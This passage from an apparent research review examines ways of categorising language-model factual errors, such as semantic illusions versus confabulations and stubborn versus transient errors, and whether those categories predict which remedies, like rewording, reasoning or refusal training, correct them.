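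Fewer than 6% of the questions fell between the two extremes, with one to five correct answers. This is weaker evidence for two distinct kinds than it seems, because a low temperature exaggerates the separation. If a model chooses between two answers and picks the right one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will pick it 88% of the time at 0.5. A lower temperature therefore produces more questions where every answer is right or every answer is wrong, even if the underlying probabilities vary smoothly.

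*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), tried to correct errors by steering 48 attention heads. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13–21% of the errors a model made despite knowing the answer and 5–7% of those it made because it lacked the knowledge. However, each kind of error had its own steering direction, which they tested only on that kind. Applying both directions to both kinds would show whether the right direction depends on the category or whether one kind is just easier to correct.

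### Facts the model stores but can't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) reduced the circularity in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by using different tasks for the label and the outcome. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the text leading up to each one. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it there, by completing the text or answering a question, in more than half of its gradable responses. It counted as known if the model passed the same threshold on each of four separate questions asked without the surrounding text. Two of those questions reversed the direction, such as asking which band first played at a venue rather than where the band first played.

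The remedy was to let the model reason before answering. In models built to reason, this recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, and 5–20% of those that weren't encoded.

This is good evidence that the label predicts the response to the remedy, but encoded facts may have been closer to the threshold already. A model that passes three of the four questions easily and scores 45% on the last is counted as not knowing the fact, just like a model that scores zero on all four, but reasoning has to raise its scores much less. An incremental test would predict the response from the known labels and the scores without reasoning, then check whether adding encoding improves the prediction.

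*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar continuous measure, the model's ranking of the correct answer's first token. In 16 open models, supplying that token and letting the model continue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. Supplying a random first token lowered accuracy. The method can't be used in practice because it requires the answer, and the token gives away part of that answer. But the token's original rank predicted how often this worked. Supplying the token fixed about two-thirds of errors when it had been the model's second to fifth choice, and under a third when it had ranked below the top thousand. Any proposed category of recall failure should improve on predictions made from that rank alone.

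### Semantic illusions and confabulations

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) defined their categories by whether rewording the question helps. They asked each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings. An error is a semantic illusion if any attempt gives the correct answer, and a confabulation if every attempt gives a confident wrong answer. If no attempt is correct but at least one expresses uncertainty, the error goes into a separate category.

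They then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Methods that rely on uncertainty corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, but they also did better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

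Every kind of method corrected semantic illusions more easily than confabulations, so confabulations may just be harder questions. The categories could still help in choosing a remedy. Methods that model how answers vary with the prompt did especially well on semantic illusions but corrected almost no confabulations. Only outside knowledge had a clearly meaningful effect on confabulations. But these are small groups of methods that differ in many ways, so this is weaker evidence than a planned comparison of two remedies.

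Kim and colleagues anticipate the objection that confabulations resist rewording by definition. They reply that the methods were given only the original question, and that the gap also appears for methods that use no paraphrases. This addresses the direct overlap between label and remedy but not difficulty, because a question the model gets wrong in dozens of attempts will probably defeat most other methods too. The share of correct answers across the paraphrases is a natural baseline. For a typical semantic illusion, it was only 17% in Gemma and 13% in Llama.

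Because those shares are low, the boundary also depends on how many paraphrases are tried. If each new paraphrase has an independent 17% chance of success, all ten will fail about 16% of the time, and at 13% they will fail about 25% of the time. When all ten fail, the question counts as a confabulation instead of a semantic illusion. The researchers acknowledge that more attempts can turn confabulations into semantic illusions but never the reverse. They found that labels from ten paraphrases agreed well with labels from all 30 (a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.8).

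The instructions matter even more. Adding one that allowed the model to say "I don't know" changed the mix of errors considerably:

| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| With the instruction | 64% | 4% | 32% |

A single added prompt therefore changed the category of most confabulations. Kim and colleagues describe their labels as diagnostics rather than intrinsic properties of the model, which seems right.

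### Stubborn and transient errors

Another way to sort errors is by whether the model repeats them. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) calls an error stubborn if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer with confidence, and transient if its answers vary. Stubborn errors resemble the ghosts that Darshan and colleagues counted.

Their hypothesis is that a stubborn error rests on brittle memorisation, so a small disturbance should change how the model would need to adjust its weights. They compute the gradient $g$ of the loss on the model's own answer with respect to the weights of the last layer, add random noise to the input, and compute the gradient $g'$ again. The score is

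$$S = \lVert g \rVert \,(1 - \cos(g, g'))$$

If $g$ is (3, 4) and the noise changes it to (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and $S$ is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. If the noise changes it to (−4, 3), the cosine is 0 and $S$ is 5, which suggests an error.

To isolate errors that persist across samples, they sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions where the answers agreed. On this subset, the score separated wrong from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.70–0.78 across two models and three datasets. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of sampled answers varies, reached 0.58–0.71, but it was at a disadvantage because the filter had removed most of the variation it depends on.

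These results show that the gradients contain information about whether a consistent answer is wrong, but not that stubborn and transient errors are different kinds. The score is meant to be high for both, and Liew and colleagues note that it doesn't sort errors into the two categories. It may also flag rare facts that the model has memorised correctly. Liew and colleagues didn't test any fixes, so it remains open whether stubborn errors need a different fix from transient ones.

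*HACK* tests whether confident errors recur when the prompt changes. Simhi and colleagues took the errors that models made despite knowing the answer and selected those made with high certainty, which were 9–43% of the total depending on the model, dataset and measure. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by the probability of the first token, the sets of confident errors from different prompts had a Jaccard overlap of 26–41%, compared with 5–14% for random sets of errors of the same size.

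A confident error under one prompt predicts a confident error under another fairly well. But groups made by splitting a continuous scale at a threshold can be just as repeatable, so the finding supports treating confidence as a stable measurement rather than confident errors as a separate category.

### Two remedies crossed with two kinds of error

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) come closest to a full interaction test in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They labelled errors by intervening inside the model. For a prompt such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", they blocked attention to the tokens that name the subject and measured how much the predicted answer changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning that the model relied on something it had learned about the subject. "Chicago" would be an example. They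 called all other errors unassociated.

They then trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse to answer, using only one kind of error at a time along with correct answers to preserve. The table gives refusal rates on 200 new examples of each kind:

| Trained to refuse | Unassociated errors refused | Associated errors refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unassociated errors | 82% | 28% |
| Associated errors | 23.5% | 33% |

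The difference of differences is 0.54 − (−0.095), or about 0.64. Treating the cells as independent gives a standard error of about 0.06, although this ignores variation between training runs. The categories clearly predict how the model responds to this training.

Nearly all of the practical benefit is for unassociated errors, though. For associated errors, the better training raised refusals by only 5 points, with a standard error of about 4.6. The model trained on unassociated errors refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, about the same as its refusal rate for associated errors. So its refusals apparently didn't distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

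The internal states fit this pattern. Probes on the last token distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. At layer 25, the unassociated errors also formed a visible cluster, while the associated errors overlapped with correct answers. A team that clustered these activations might well have found the category of unassociated errors and missed the category of associated ones.

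Subject popularity is an obvious known label to add. Among the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors, compared with 34% among the most-viewed. Page views alone distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87. Cheang and colleagues report the probes and page views separately, so it isn't clear how much the internal states add once popularity is known.

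### What clustering could add to behavioural categories

Most of these studies defined their categories by behaviour first and looked at internal states afterwards, if at all. This order makes a classifier a better test, because one that predicts behavioural labels from activations could fail, unlike one that only recovers the boundaries k-means drew. Behavioural labels also work for models whose weights are private, so Calderon and colleagues could include GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

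Behavioural labels are costly to produce and cover only what someone thought to test. They require a known correct answer and many attempts at each question. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of profiling one frontier model at around $500. A single behavioural category can also include failures with different causes. A model may repeat the same wrong answer because its training data contained a common misconception, or because it strongly associates two names.

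Clustering could help with both problems. It could suggest ways to divide a behavioural category that nobody had proposed, and assigning a new question to a cluster takes one run of the model instead of dozens. None of these studies checked whether clusters of activations predict the response to remedies beyond what the behavioural labels do. A team could do so as follows:

1. Label the errors by behaviour, and cluster the activations within one category, such as errors despite knowledge.
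2. Fix the clusters, and assign the held-back errors to them.
3. Try at least two remedies on the held-back errors, such as rewording the question and letting the model reason.
4. On part of these results, fit one predictor of success from the remedy, the known labels and how the remedy's effect varies with them. Fit another that also lets the effect vary by cluster.
5. Compare the two on the remaining questions.

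The behavioural labels should come from different attempts than the outcomes. Otherwise a lucky answer can affect both.

### Whether useful categories need to be mechanisms

An engineer can reasonably argue that the mechanisms inside the model don't matter. If rewording helps with one group of failures and a search engine helps with another, sorting them saves money and corrects more answers. This is Hennig's constructive aim, and a good interaction test on held-back failures is enough evidence for it.

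The grouping may stop working when the model or the questions change. In the Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts with an encoding failure fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest. In GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, only 2–5% of the facts weren't encoded. A rule that sends missing-knowledge errors to a search engine would handle most of the small model's failures but few of the frontier models' failures on the same facts.

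Individual errors also carry over poorly between models. *HACK* compared two models' errors on questions both knew the answers to and found a Jaccard overlap of only 0.09–0.16. That is more than the 0.03–0.05 expected from unrelated sets covering 5–10% of the questions, but far too little to reuse one model's labels for another. Within a model, some structure carried over better between prompt styles. Detectors trained on errors from one style lost less than 5 points of accuracy on another, even though the errors themselves overlapped by only 0.29–0.47.

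Knowing the mechanism behind a category helps a team predict which changes will matter, though the category may still not last, because retraining can change the mechanism. If a team knows its model treats every month as 30 days long, it can expect a calendar tool to fix the error and the error to return if the tool is switched off. It would have to run more tests to learn this if it knew only that "group 2 responds to remedy B".

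Prediction is enough for a single model that keeps receiving similar questions. If the model or the questions change often, the team should repeat the remedy test after each change. With 100 new failures per cell, the repeated test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of differences of 0.27. That is enough to show that a strong interaction has disappeared, but not that a modest one has weakened.
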